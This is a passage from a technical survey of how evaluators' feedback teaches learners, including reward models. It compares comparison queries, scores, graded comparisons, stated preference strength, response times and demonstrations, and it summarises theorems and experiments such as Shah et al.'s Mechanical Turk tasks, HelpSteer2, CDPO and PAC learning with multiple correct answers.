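| Half-space, coordinates from 0 to N | up to n | d log(Nd) × log n |
| Half-space, margin γ, longest point ρ | up to n | d log(ρ/γ) × log n |

The table shows how the worst-case number of queries grows, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

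A weighted checklist illustrates bounded bit-length. Suppose the evaluator has 20 yes-or-no criteria, each with its own weight, and a pass mark. There are over a million possible patterns of ticks, and for each one, some choice of weights rejects it and accepts all the others. Learning the evaluator's rule from labels alone may therefore require a label for every pattern. With comparisons, the number of queries needed grows roughly with the square of the number of criteria.

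A large margin doesn't help if there are as many dimensions as points. Kane and colleagues give an example in which each of n points has a coordinate that no other point shares. The margin is at least 1/8, yet the learner needs a number of queries proportional to n. If every answer can go wrong in its own way, the learner finds out nothing about it by comparing the others. This is a concern for language models because there is no agreed short list of qualities that describes their answers.

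### Ordinary data

Worst-case arrangements may say little about data that nobody designed to be difficult. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, studied points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, with a learner that may misjudge a fraction ε of them. They found that choosing the queries and comparing points each achieve little alone:

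- A learner that chooses which points to label needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) labels. In ten dimensions, making the error a thousand times smaller multiplies this bound by about 285.
- A learner that gets labels and comparisons on random points needs at least on the order of 1/ε points. The target may cut a thin cap off the ball, and until a sampled point falls inside it, no answer can reveal whether the cap is there.
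- A learner that chooses its queries and can also ask for comparisons needs only on the order of d log(1/ε).

Their method, which works for a broad family of distributions including the normal distribution, divides the job between the two kinds of query. Subtracting one reward from another cancels the constant b:

f(x) − f(y) = w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂)

The learner can therefore use comparisons to estimate the weights, or at least their proportions. Once these estimates are accurate enough, it can rank all the answers by quality and use labels to find the cut-off by binary search.

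Hopkins and colleagues also introduced an average-case version of inference dimension, a function g(n) that gives the largest probability, over all targets, that a random sample of n points contains no point whose label can be inferred from the rest. For half-spaces with comparisons, g(n) shrinks roughly as 2 to the power of −n², provided that the points are neither too spread out nor too concentrated near any one boundary. Random data almost never produces arrangements like the one with rapidly growing distances. Labelling n random points exactly then takes an expected number of queries on the order of d log² n.

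### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The inferences so far depend on every answer being correct. One wrong comparison can tilt a wedge and mislabel thousands of points. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to an evaluator who makes mistakes. In its model, she repeats a mistake whenever she is asked the same question, so taking a majority vote over repeated answers doesn't help, and the learner has to get redundancy from different questions.

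It does so by collecting many comparisons among a set of n answers and sorting the answers into the order that contradicts as few comparisons as possible. Braverman and Mossel had earlier shown that, with high probability, no answer in this order is more than about log n places from its true position. The order is unreliable for close neighbours but reliable for answers far apart, so the learner bases its inferences on well-separated pairs.

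If the evaluator is right with a probability of at least ½ + λ on every query, the number of queries still grows only with log(1/ε), but the proven bound also contains the factor 1/λ¹⁰. For an evaluator who is right 70% of the time, λ is 0.2 and this factor is almost ten million. Based on channel capacity alone, that evaluator would need to give only about eight times as many answers as a perfect one. The bound was proven for one algorithm and may be very loose, so it establishes how the number of queries grows but is not a practical estimate of how many are needed.

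Comparisons give the learner a guarantee that ordinary accuracy figures don't provide. With high probability, every label it gives is right, although it may answer "I don't know" on a small share of cases. With labels alone, no finite number of queries can guarantee this on a full circle, because however many points the evaluator has accepted, a line could still cut off any point between them.

The logarithmic growth disappears if her answers become nearly random on close calls. This happens in the Bradley–Terry model, where the chance of a correct comparison exceeds one half by only about a quarter of the gap in reward when that gap is small. Hopkins and colleagues prove that some targets in the plane require on the order of 1/ε queries when errors follow this pattern both for comparisons of similar answers and for labels near the boundary. The main advantage of comparisons is then the reliability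 of the labels the learner gives.

### Other one-bit questions

A learner can also overcome the difficulty with the circle by inventing examples. If it can request a label for any point in the plane, not just those in the pool, it can find the line with a logarithmic number of labels. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows that this doesn't work for every class. If the acceptable answers form a single range on a line, the range may be so narrow that even invented examples keep falling outside it.

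Invented examples can also be meaningless to the person judging them. Lang and Baum reported in 1992 that such queries can work poorly when a human answers them. Kane and colleagues suggest using a generative model to produce realistic examples. They also point out that a comparison is itself a query about an invented example, since when b is zero, asking whether x is better than y is the same as asking for a label on the point x − y. An evaluator can read two answers and say which is better, even though nobody could read and judge the difference between them as an example in its own right.

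*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) lets the learner ask whether all the answers in a region are acceptable, or whether all are unacceptable. In the plane, two lines can divide any pool into four parts that each hold about a quarter of the answers. A straight boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers can't pass through all four parts, so the learner needs at most eight questions to find a part in which every answer has the same label. For any class of VC dimension d, with a suitable family of regions, the learner can label a pool of n answers using on the order of d log n questions, even where comparisons fail.

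The bit count doesn't measure how much work the evaluator does. She can quickly confirm that all 250 answers are acceptable if the region has a simple description she can reason about, such as "under 100 words and no technical terms". Otherwise she may have to read all 250 to give the same one-bit answer. The formal measure Kontonis and colleagues use, the VC dimension of the family of regions, limits how many bits it takes to describe the question but not how long it takes to answer.

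People can also compare labels instead of outputs. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (2022) considers a learner that shows one example and asks which of two categories fits it better. With ten categories, nine such questions are always enough to find the best one, because each question eliminates one category. The format therefore saves queries only when the learner can skip some of those questions.

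Sometimes the learner can use only yes-or-no labels if it assumes more about the target. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the weights come from a known list of D options. For example, the evaluator might care about just one of 20 qualities (D = 20), while the learner knows neither which one nor the pass mark. With n answers, a separate binary search for each quality would take on the order of D log n labels, or about 200 for 1,000 answers. Black and colleagues reduce this to the order of D + log n by choosing labels that advance all the searches at once.

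### Ranking without a pass mark

Comparisons alone don't reveal the zero point of the reward scale, which here is the pass mark. On the circle, the learner can still find the worst answer with 21 comparisons, but can't tell whether it passes. The last step of the wedge argument also fails, because the learner can infer that every answer in the wedge is at least as good as q, but not that any of them passes.

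Suppose two replies both wrongly attribute the seasons to the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the evaluator picks the better-written one. Her choice is recorded in the same way as a choice between two correct explanations. A system trained on such choices can pick the best of ten drafts, but the choices give it no basis for rejecting all ten.

Once the learner has ranked 1,000 answers, it can use binary search to find the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable ones with only ten correct labels. But the search closes in on the borderline, so the last few labels are for the answers the evaluator finds hardest to judge, and she may not be able to label them reliably. She may be sure that one reply is more condescending than another but have no firm view on how much condescension is too much.

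## Scores against comparisons

To score an answer, the evaluator has to place it on a scale without another answer to compare it with. She may find this hard, as she may when looking for a pass mark. But a score from 1 to 100 can carry up to 6.6 bits of information, while a comparison can carry at most 1 bit.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) considers but rejects the obvious argument for scores. On that argument, comparisons should never be worth more than scores, because the scores for two answers show which is better, but the comparison doesn't show what the scores were. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no manipulation of data can add information about its source.

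A comparison computed from scores carries less information than the scores themselves. Suppose true quality and scoring errors both follow bell curves with the same spread. A score then carries at most half a bit about quality, however many points the scale has. A comparison computed from two such scores is right 75% of the time and carries about 0.28 bits.

The argument fails because people who compare two answers don't seem to score each one and subtract. For example, someone may see at once which of two circles is bigger without being able to estimate the size of either reliably. Scores also depend on how harshly a person marks, which varies between people and can drift during a session. A shift that moves both scores equally doesn't affect a comparison. A direct comparison can therefore be more accurate than one inferred from the same person's scores.

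### Error and time in seven tasks

Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks, paid them 20 cents each, and randomly assigned each worker to a scoring or a comparison version. In the age task, workers either estimated people's ages from photographs or picked the older person in each pair. They then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive scores was higher, counting a tie as half an error.

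Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, report these results:

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
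| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with one another. Comparisons did better on six of the seven tasks, but only circles and piano notes show a large gap. The two-point differences for spelling and taglines go in opposite directions and mean little with about 50 workers per version. The 2014 paper reported a 46% error for distance scores, which would have been the most striking result, but the 2015 paper puts it at 20%.

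For circles, the difference in information is larger than the difference in error suggests. If every answer has the same chance of being wrong, a comparison can carry at most 0.67 bits at a 6% error rate and 0.34 bits at a 17% error rate. Asking directly about doubles the information the learner can get from each comparison.

The comparison versions took less time, but the times are for whole tasks. Both versions of a task covered the same items, and the comparison version presented them in pairs. If each item appeared in one pair, workers gave half as many answers. The ten photographs in the age task would then have made five pairs, at about 6 seconds per comparison against 7 seconds per score. Across the seven tasks, a comparison would have taken between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as a score. So most of the time saved probably came from asking fewer questions. People can also take in a photograph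 at a glance, whereas they have to read two long replies to compare them.

### The crossover condition

The learner usually wants to combine many answers into an estimate of each item's quality. In Shah and colleagues' model, each of d items has a true quality wⱼ between −B and B. A score equals wⱼ plus random error with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the evaluator perceives the difference wⱼ − wₖ plus random error with standard deviation σ, and reports only which item seems better.

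The minimax error is the error of the best possible estimation method on the set of qualities that is hardest for it. With n answers spread evenly over the items or pairs, and n large, the average squared error per item is

- σ_c² × d/n for scores
- between b_ℓσ² × d/n and b_uσ² × d/n for comparisons.

The factors b_ℓ and b_u depend on σ and B but not on d or n. Doubling the number of answers therefore halves the error for both forms, and doubling the number of items doubles it. Although a comparison returns one bit and a score returns a number, neither form gains on the other as the data grow. The choice depends on the noise:

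- Comparisons are better if b_uσ² < σ_c².
- Scores are better if b_ℓσ² > σ_c².

These conditions leave a wide gap. The 2014 paper gives explicit values, b_u = 5/κ² and b_ℓ = 0.0008κ, where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)) and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If B and σ are both 1, the theorem guarantees a win for comparisons only when scores are more than 100 times as noisy, and a win for scores only when their noise is less than about 1/240 of the comparison noise. Every realistic case falls between these two thresholds. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* proves tighter lower bounds on the error from comparisons, which extends the range where scores are certain to win.

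A standard large-sample calculation gives a more precise answer when the items are close in quality relative to the noise. The error from comparisons is then about 0.79σ² × d/n, so comparisons are more accurate than scores if σ is less than about 1.13σ_c. The factor is 0.79 because each comparison gives information about two items, but keeping only the sign of the difference discards about 36% of that information. If the items are far apart in quality, the error from comparisons is larger because most of their results are predictable.

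Subtracting one score from another combines two errors, so a comparison computed from scores has noise of √2σ_c, or about 1.41σ_c. In *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and colleagues (2016) conclude from the Mechanical Turk results that direct comparisons typically have less noise than that. But to beat scores with the same number of answers, they need at least 20% less. By a rough conversion that treats all pairs as equally far apart, comparisons of circles and piano notes meet this threshold, while comparisons of ages and distances do not.

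Shah and colleagues also estimated qualities from the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time. For piano notes, comparisons gave a squared error of 0.444, against 0.508 for scores. For spelling, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 and 0.350, but comparisons ranked the texts more accurately. Comparisons did much better on distances, but that result deserves little weight because the 2014 and 2015 papers report identical figures for it, even though the error rate of the underlying scores fell from 46% to 20% between them.

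The 2014 paper's advice is to collect a few scores and a few comparisons on questions with known answers, measure the noise in each, and then choose between them. This is harder for qualities such as tact, because nobody knows the true values.

### Rankings and graded comparisons

A ranking keeps the main advantage of comparisons, since the evaluator judges outputs against each other, but it can carry more information than a single comparison. Ordering four outputs gives a preference for all six pairs and can carry up to 4.6 bits. The evaluator reads four outputs, whereas six separate comparisons would have her read twelve. Picking only the best of the four carries up to 2 bits.

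Shah and colleagues extended their analysis to choosing the best of m items and found that m changes only the constant factors in the error. They note that noise increases with the number of options and cite a psychology recommendation to show people no more than seven. A ranking still leaves out how far apart the outputs are, because the evaluator gives the same order whether the second output is nearly as good as the first or nearly as bad as the third.

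A graded comparison collects some of that missing information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score two answers to the same prompt on five-point scales and then choose among six grades, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction. A choice among six grades can carry up to 2.6 bits. The grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which means the five-point scale was too coarse to record some differences that people could see.

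Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each form of feedback, starting from the same language model, and tested how often they picked the better of two answers on a benchmark called RewardBench:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Comparisons without grades | 91.5% |
| Comparisons weighted by grade | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then comparisons weighted by grade | 93.7% |

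Scores and graded comparisons did about equally well, and combining them did slightly better than either alone. The test doesn't cleanly separate the two, because the same annotators gave their scores just before comparing. The team also discarded 10% of tasks because annotators disagreed widely and another 22% because their preferences averaged out to no preference. Annotators had agreed only moderately on the raw comparisons.

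Scores also have fixed meanings, so a developer can discard every answer below a chosen level. A predicted helpfulness of 4, for example, means "perfectly helpful". In contrast, rewards from the best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 and had meaning only relative to other answers to the same prompt. Annotators comparing two answers could mark that neither was valid, but the team left those judgements out of training.

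### What comparisons within a prompt leave out

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons also have a defect that no amount of data can fix. They prove that no training method that uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always select the model the developer would prefer.

Suppose prompt A asks for the safe dose of a medicine and prompt B asks why the Earth has seasons. Model 1 gives the right dose but explains the seasons in clumsy prose. Model 2 gives a dangerous dose but explains the seasons a little more elegantly. The evaluator prefers Model 1 on prompt A and Model 2 on prompt B, so the record contains one win for each model and no indication that the first win matters more.

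The proof makes this general:

1. Take two possible targets. Under the first, the better answer to A is worth 10 points more than the worse one, and the better answer to B is worth 1 point more. Under the second, these values are swapped.
2. The same answer wins on each prompt under both targets, so an evaluator with either target gives the same response to every comparison.
3. A method that sees only those responses must select the same model in both cases.
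4. Model 1 is better under the first target and Model 2 under the second, so the method is wrong in one of them.

More comparisons don't help distinguish the two targets, because the targets agree on all of them. A comparison may carry a full bit of information about which answer is better without carrying any about how to weigh one prompt against another.

The result matters only if the learner has to trade one prompt off against another. A model that could give the right dose and explain the seasons elegantly would be best under both targets. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model needs only the correct order to pick the best output. That is enough for choosing among ten drafts of one reply, but training a network to improve one reply can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out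 examples during a training run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, although the average improved. These increases could also come from imperfect generalisation, so they don't prove that the model faced an unavoidable tradeoff.

Strength of preference can matter within a single prompt too. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between an action that is consistently mediocre and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Knowing that people prefer good outcomes to mediocre ones, and mediocre ones to catastrophic ones, doesn't tell the system whether the gamble is worth taking.

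### Asking what an improvement is worth

Like comparisons, ordinary scores may not show how much better one answer is than another, since 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as 1 out of 5. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labellers to pick the better of two answers and state the most they would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the worse one. For part of the data, the labellers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The researchers collected more than 25,000 judgements and divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation, so that labellers who stated larger amounts would not count for more.

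The labellers reported that adding an amount took about 6–10% longer than a comparison alone. If that estimate is right, the amount improves oversight bandwidth as long as it adds more than about 10% to the useful information. The estimate is informal, though, and the labels were noisy, with labellers agreeing about 67% of the time on a small set that several of them labelled.

The researchers compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with their variant, CDPO. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. CDPO fits the size of that shift to the stated amount.

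The first test used pairs of artificial models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. This is the most direct evidence that the theorem matters in practice, because the labellers' overall preference is an independent check.

In the second test, an existing reward model served as the evaluator. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But here CDPO received the exact difference in reward for every pair, which no person could provide.

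The third test trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human judgements. The first five rows show how often the trained model ranked a held-out pair as the labeller had:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
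| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO is less accurate on style and somewhat more accurate on substance. But most of these figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and other settings matter more than the choice of method. When the researchers varied how strongly training held the model to its starting point, CDPO's accuracy on all pairs ranged from 34% to 65%.

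### Recovering strength without asking for it

The theorem assumes that the target determines the result of each comparison, but real evaluators are inconsistent, and their inconsistency may carry information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the higher-reward option wins more often when the gap in reward is larger, so the two targets in the proof would produce different win rates, and enough comparisons could distinguish them.

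Whitfill and Slocum object that datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, so nobody can observe a win rate. Sun and colleagues show that a neural network can get around this by pooling evidence from similar answers. They prove that, under suitable smoothness conditions, its estimated reward differences approach the true ones as data accumulate. Reward differences are still hard to estimate when one answer almost always wins, because a small error in the estimated win rate causes about 25 times as large an error in the reward difference at 99% as at 50%. The learner could reduce this problem by comparing intermediate answers and adding up the smaller differences.

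The other, more serious objection is that win rates don't measure how much a difference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a sentence without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer a safe dose to a dangerous one, so the win rates are almost equal even though the choice of dose matters far more. If s is the amount of noise in judgements on a given prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula applies to the gap divided by s, so win rates determine only the ratio of gap to noise. A gap of 10 with s = 2 gives the same 99.3% as a gap of 1 with s = 0.2. Sun and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that noise has the same distribution for every prompt. The assumption is doubtful, because how easily people notice a difference isn't the same as how much they care about it.

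Whitfill and Slocum also argue that their data contradict Bradley–Terry, because the stated amounts don't follow the logistic curve they think the model implies. That evidence is weak because the model assumes logistic noise around any given gap but doesn't specify how gaps vary from one pair to the next. Their stronger evidence is that CDPO predicted the stated amounts on held-out pairs with 56% lower squared error than DPO. The amounts therefore contained a learnable signal that DPO had not extracted from the comparisons.

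Response times can also indicate how strongly a person prefers one option, and they take no extra effort from the evaluator. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) models a person as accumulating noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. In this model, people choose faster as the gap in preference grows, even after the choice has become almost certain. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) drops the assumptions about how response times are distributed, and reports better predictions in an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards.

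Raw response times also reflect reading speed and the length of the text. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues therefore use only the order of response times within similar groups, such as comparisons by one annotator. In simulations, their method matched a standard reward model with 61–83% of the data. For language models, they tested it using agreement between annotators, instead of response times, to indicate preference strength. Neither response times nor agreement clearly solves the problem of the spelling mistake, because people can spot it quickly and unanimously.

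Comparisons across prompts can sometimes show which gap is larger. Suppose the evaluator ranks the dangerous dose below the clumsy explanation and the safe dose above the elegant one. The gap on A then contains the gap on B, so it must be larger. If the two ranges only partly overlap, the order doesn't settle which gap is larger. Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, comparisons across prompts are also more accurate on average than comparisons within a prompt, because the gaps in reward tend to be bigger. But all this requires one scale of reward for every prompt, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for a good answer about medicine to be better than a good answer about the seasons. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) also warns that reward may change so sharply between prompts that what a learner finds out about one does not transfer to another.

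The evaluator can avoid that question by judging which of two improvements matters more, such as correcting the dose or polishing the explanation. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength is enough to identify the reward function up to its zero point and unit. A single judgment of this kind still carries at most one bit, but it separates the two targets in the proof, which no number of comparisons within a prompt can do. The evaluator must read four answers instead of two to make such a judgment.

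## Learning from demonstrations when many answers are correct

Suppose the evaluator writes her own answer about the seasons instead of judging someone else's. Her 200 words on the tilt of the Earth's axis give the learner one acceptable answer, but the learner can't tell whether she would also accept a shorter one, or one that focuses on midsummer in Australia. The demonstration doesn't show how she would judge any other answer, while a comparison at least includes a second one.

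Theorems have many proofs, and questions have many good explanations. If each prompt had a single correct answer, showing it would rule out all the others. When there are many, a demonstration doesn't show whether a different answer is wrong. An assistant has to produce only one correct answer, which is easier than finding them all, but it may produce one the evaluator never showed.

### Three kinds of feedback

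Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, work out what a learner can achieve in this situation. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard requirement that a learner very probably ends up with a low error rate.) The target assigns each prompt a set of at most ℓ correct answers, and the learner succeeds if its one answer belongs to that set. Training prompts arrive at random, and the learner gets the same kind of feedback on all of them:

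- the full set of correct answers
- a demonstration, which is one correct answer that the evaluator may choose in any way she likes
- a check, in which the learner proposes an answer and the evaluator says whether it is correct

The full set of correct answers is mainly a theoretical benchmark, since nobody can list every good explanation of the seasons. A learner that had this set could work out the result of any check and produce a demonstration. Demonstrations and checks are harder to rank. With 1,024 possible answers, a demonstration can carry up to 10 bits and a check at most 1, but a demonstration can never show that an answer is wrong.

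A learner can answer correctly without identifying every correct answer. Suppose the correct answers are A and B on some prompts and A and C on the others, in any pattern. The learner can always answer A without any feedback, even though it could never predict the full set of correct answers for each prompt.

### A case where one check is enough

In an adapted version of an example from Hanneke and colleagues, an assistant can reply to any question in plain text, with a diagram or with a worked example. The hypothesis class contains many lenient targets and one strict one:

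- Under a lenient target, plain text is always acceptable. One of the other two replies is acceptable as well, and which one depends on the question. Every possible pattern of diagrams and worked examples has its own lenient target.
- Under the strict target, plain text is never acceptable, and both other replies always are.

The learner can tell the two kinds apart with one check, by proposing a plain-text reply to any question. If the evaluator accepts it, plain text will be right on every later question. If she rejects it, a diagram will be right on every later question.

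Now suppose the evaluator gives demonstrations instead, and on each question she happens to follow the pattern, showing a diagram or a worked example and never plain text. She could give exactly the same demonstrations under the strict target, so however many she gives, they can't show which kind of target she has.

Suppose the strict target has probability 1/3 and a fair coin decides the pattern for each question. On a question the learner hasn't seen, plain text is wrong if the target is strict, which has probability 1/3. A diagram is wrong if the target is lenient and the pattern calls for a worked example, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A worked example is also wrong with probability 1/3, by the same reasoning. So whatever the learner does, it gets a third of new questions wrong on average, and if there are enough questions, nearly all of them are new.

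Each demonstration on a new question carries two-thirds of a bit about the target on average, because it reveals part of the pattern if the target is lenient. A thousand of them carry about 667 bits, but the error rate on new questions is still one third. The check carries only 0.92 bits and brings the error rate to zero. Information about the target can therefore fail to lower the error rate if it concerns the wrong part of the target.

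The result depends on how the evaluator chooses among correct replies. If she chose evenly, she would use plain text half the time under any lenient target, so ten demonstrations without it would be strong evidence for the strict target. Some models do use her choice as evidence about the reward in this way. Hanneke and colleagues instead require the learner to succeed however she chooses. This standard is demanding but not far-fetched, since a person who likes drawing diagrams may draw one every time, whether or not it is needed.

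### What demonstrations can teach

The example fails because two targets can accept all the same demonstrations but require different answers elsewhere. Hanneke and colleagues use this fact to give an exact test for learnability. The intersection of several targets is a rule that accepts only the answers they all accept. With finitely many possible answers, a learner can learn a class of targets from demonstrations exactly when it could learn the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 targets in that class from full sets.

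The intersections matter because, if the evaluator shows only answers that every target in a group accepts, any of those targets could be the true one. The learner has to do well against all of them at once, so most of its answers have to lie in their intersection.

The number ℓ + 1 comes from a counting argument. Suppose a group of targets has no correct answer in common on some prompt. Take one of these targets, which accepts at most ℓ answers, and for each of those answers pick a target in the group that rejects it. Together with the first target, these make at most ℓ + 1 targets with no answer in common, so there is no need to consider larger groups.

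In the example, the intersection of the strict target with a lenient one accepts only one reply to each question, either a diagram or a worked example. Any pattern of diagrams and worked examples is possible, so the right reply to one question has no bearing on the right reply to another. A learner couldn't learn such a rule even from full sets of correct replies, so the class fails the test.

Proving that the test is sufficient takes more work, because the learner can't just pick a target that fits the demonstrations and follow it. If the correct answers are always 1 and 2 and the evaluator always shows 2, a target that accepts 2 and 3 fits every demonstration. A learner that follows this target may answer 3 every time, which is wrong. The learner in the proof keeps a collection of targets that fit, and randomises its answers so that its average error is low against each of them.

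### The price of accuracy

A class that passes this test can still take a great many demonstrations to learn. To reach an error rate of ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε full sets, but it may need up to about 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations. Both figures omit logarithmic factors and a multiplier for the complexity of the class. With up to three correct answers per prompt (ℓ = 3), halving the error could take eight times as many demonstrations but only twice as many full sets.

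Hanneke and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can avoid this growth. Their construction for ℓ = 2 can be illustrated with an assistant that gives either a short or a long reply to prompts that each combine one of 100 topics with one of 100 audiences. For each of the 10,000 combinations, the evaluator has an unpredictable favourite reply, which is always acceptable. The other reply is also acceptable unless it is short and the prompt is on one particular unknown topic, or it is long and the prompt is for one particular unknown audience.

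If she always demonstrates her favourite, her demonstrations carry no information about which topic or audience is special. On a combination the learner hasn't seen, a short reply is wrong only if the topic is the special one and her favourite is long, so the error rate is 0.5%. A long reply does no better. The learner can improve only by seeing more combinations, and it needs about 6,900 random demonstrations to see half of them and lower the error rate to 0.25%.

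Checks work much faster here. If the learner keeps proposing short replies, the evaluator rejects about one in 200, and the first rejection reveals the special topic. The learner then gives long replies on that topic and short ones on all the others, and is wrong on at most one combination in 10,000. Full sets would reveal the topic just as quickly.

The exponent ℓ arises because the learner can make errors more often than the targets conflict. Demonstrations let the learner limit how often ℓ + 1 surviving targets conflict, meaning that they have no answer in common. With ℓ = 2, every possible answer to a prompt can be wrong for 1% of the surviving targets, even though three targets picked at random conflict only on the order of once in 10,000 draws. To reduce its errors to 1%, the learner may therefore have to reduce conflicts to about 0.01%, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations.

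This is the worst case, and Hanneke and colleagues describe equally complex classes for which about 1/ε demonstrations are enough. The constant in their lower bound is tiny, so for ℓ = 2 the bound exceeds the 1/ε rate only when the error is below about one in 37,000. The bound shows how fast the requirement can grow, but it doesn't predict how many demonstrations a developer would need.

### Why maximising likelihood can fail

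Developers usually train language models on demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. This method, called maximum likelihood estimation, in effect teaches the model to imitate how the evaluator picks her answers. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximum likelihood estimation can fail even when the rule for correctness is one of only two candidates.

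In their first example, the true rule accepts only answer A on every prompt, while a second rule accepts both A and B. Every demonstration is therefore A. Suppose the learner considers every way of answering that is always correct under at least one of the two rules. Maximum likelihood makes it answer A on the prompts it has seen, but the likelihood doesn't depend on its answers to other prompts, so a model that answers B on all of those fits the demonstrations as well as one that always answers A, even though it is nearly always wrong.

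The learner might instead assume that the evaluator chooses evenly among the correct answers, so that each rule predicts a single distribution. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail too. For example, a single prompt might have 200 possible answers, of which the true rule accepts 101 and a false rule accepts 100. The two rules share only one answer, and the evaluator always shows that one. The false rule gives it a probability of 1/100 and the true rule gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule. The learner then chooses evenly among the false rule's 100 answers and is right 1% of the time, whereas it would always have been right if it had repeated the demonstration.

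Maximum likelihood works if the distribution from which the evaluator picks her answers belongs to a small class that the learner knows. If the demonstrations are flawless, the number needed then grows only with the logarithm of the size of that class. But the learner has to model how the evaluator writes, down to her choice of words, when it only needs to know what makes an answer correct. If every answer to every prompt were correct, a learner could succeed with no demonstrations, but no number of demonstrations would let it reproduce her preferences on prompts it hasn't seen.

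These examples are worst cases with hand-built rules. A pretrained language model has already learned what good answers tend to look like, which may help it avoid such failures. But the examples show that fitting the demonstrations perfectly does not guarantee correct answers.

### A learner that hedges

Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that makes an assumption about correctness and none about the evaluator's style. It starts with a list of N candidate rules, one of which is true, and gives each a weight of 1. On each prompt it then goes through four steps:

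1. For each possible answer, add up the weights of the rules that accept it, and give the answer with the highest total.
2. Look at the evaluator's demonstration and delete every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.
4. Leave the other weights as they are.

In the third step, the learner raises the influence of the rules that its last answer failed to satisfy, in case one of them is true. It does this even though it never finds out whether that answer was wrong.

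This learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. The rules that double in weight accept the demonstration but reject the learner's answer. The deleted rules include all those that accept the learner's answer but reject the demonstration. Since the learner chose the answer accepted by the greatest total weight of rules, the deletions remove at least as much weight as the doubling adds, and the total never rises above N. The true rule is never deleted, and its weight doubles after every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed N, so M is at most log₂ N.

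With 1,024 rules, that means at most ten mistakes, no matter how many prompts arrive or how many correct answers each one has. A learner that takes a majority vote among the rules that still fit can make 511 mistakes on some classes of the same size. If the prompts are random and every demonstration is correct, the doubling method needs on the order of (log N)/ε demonstrations to reach an error rate of ε. If the evaluator is sometimes wrong and the learner only has to come within ε of her success rate, the guarantee requires on the order of (log N)/ε² demonstrations.

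### Why the results don't conflict

Joshi and colleagues show that a learner can succeed with a modest number of demonstrations, while Hanneke and colleagues describe a hypothesis class that can't be learned from any number of them. Both results hold because they rest on different assumptions about the hypothesis class.

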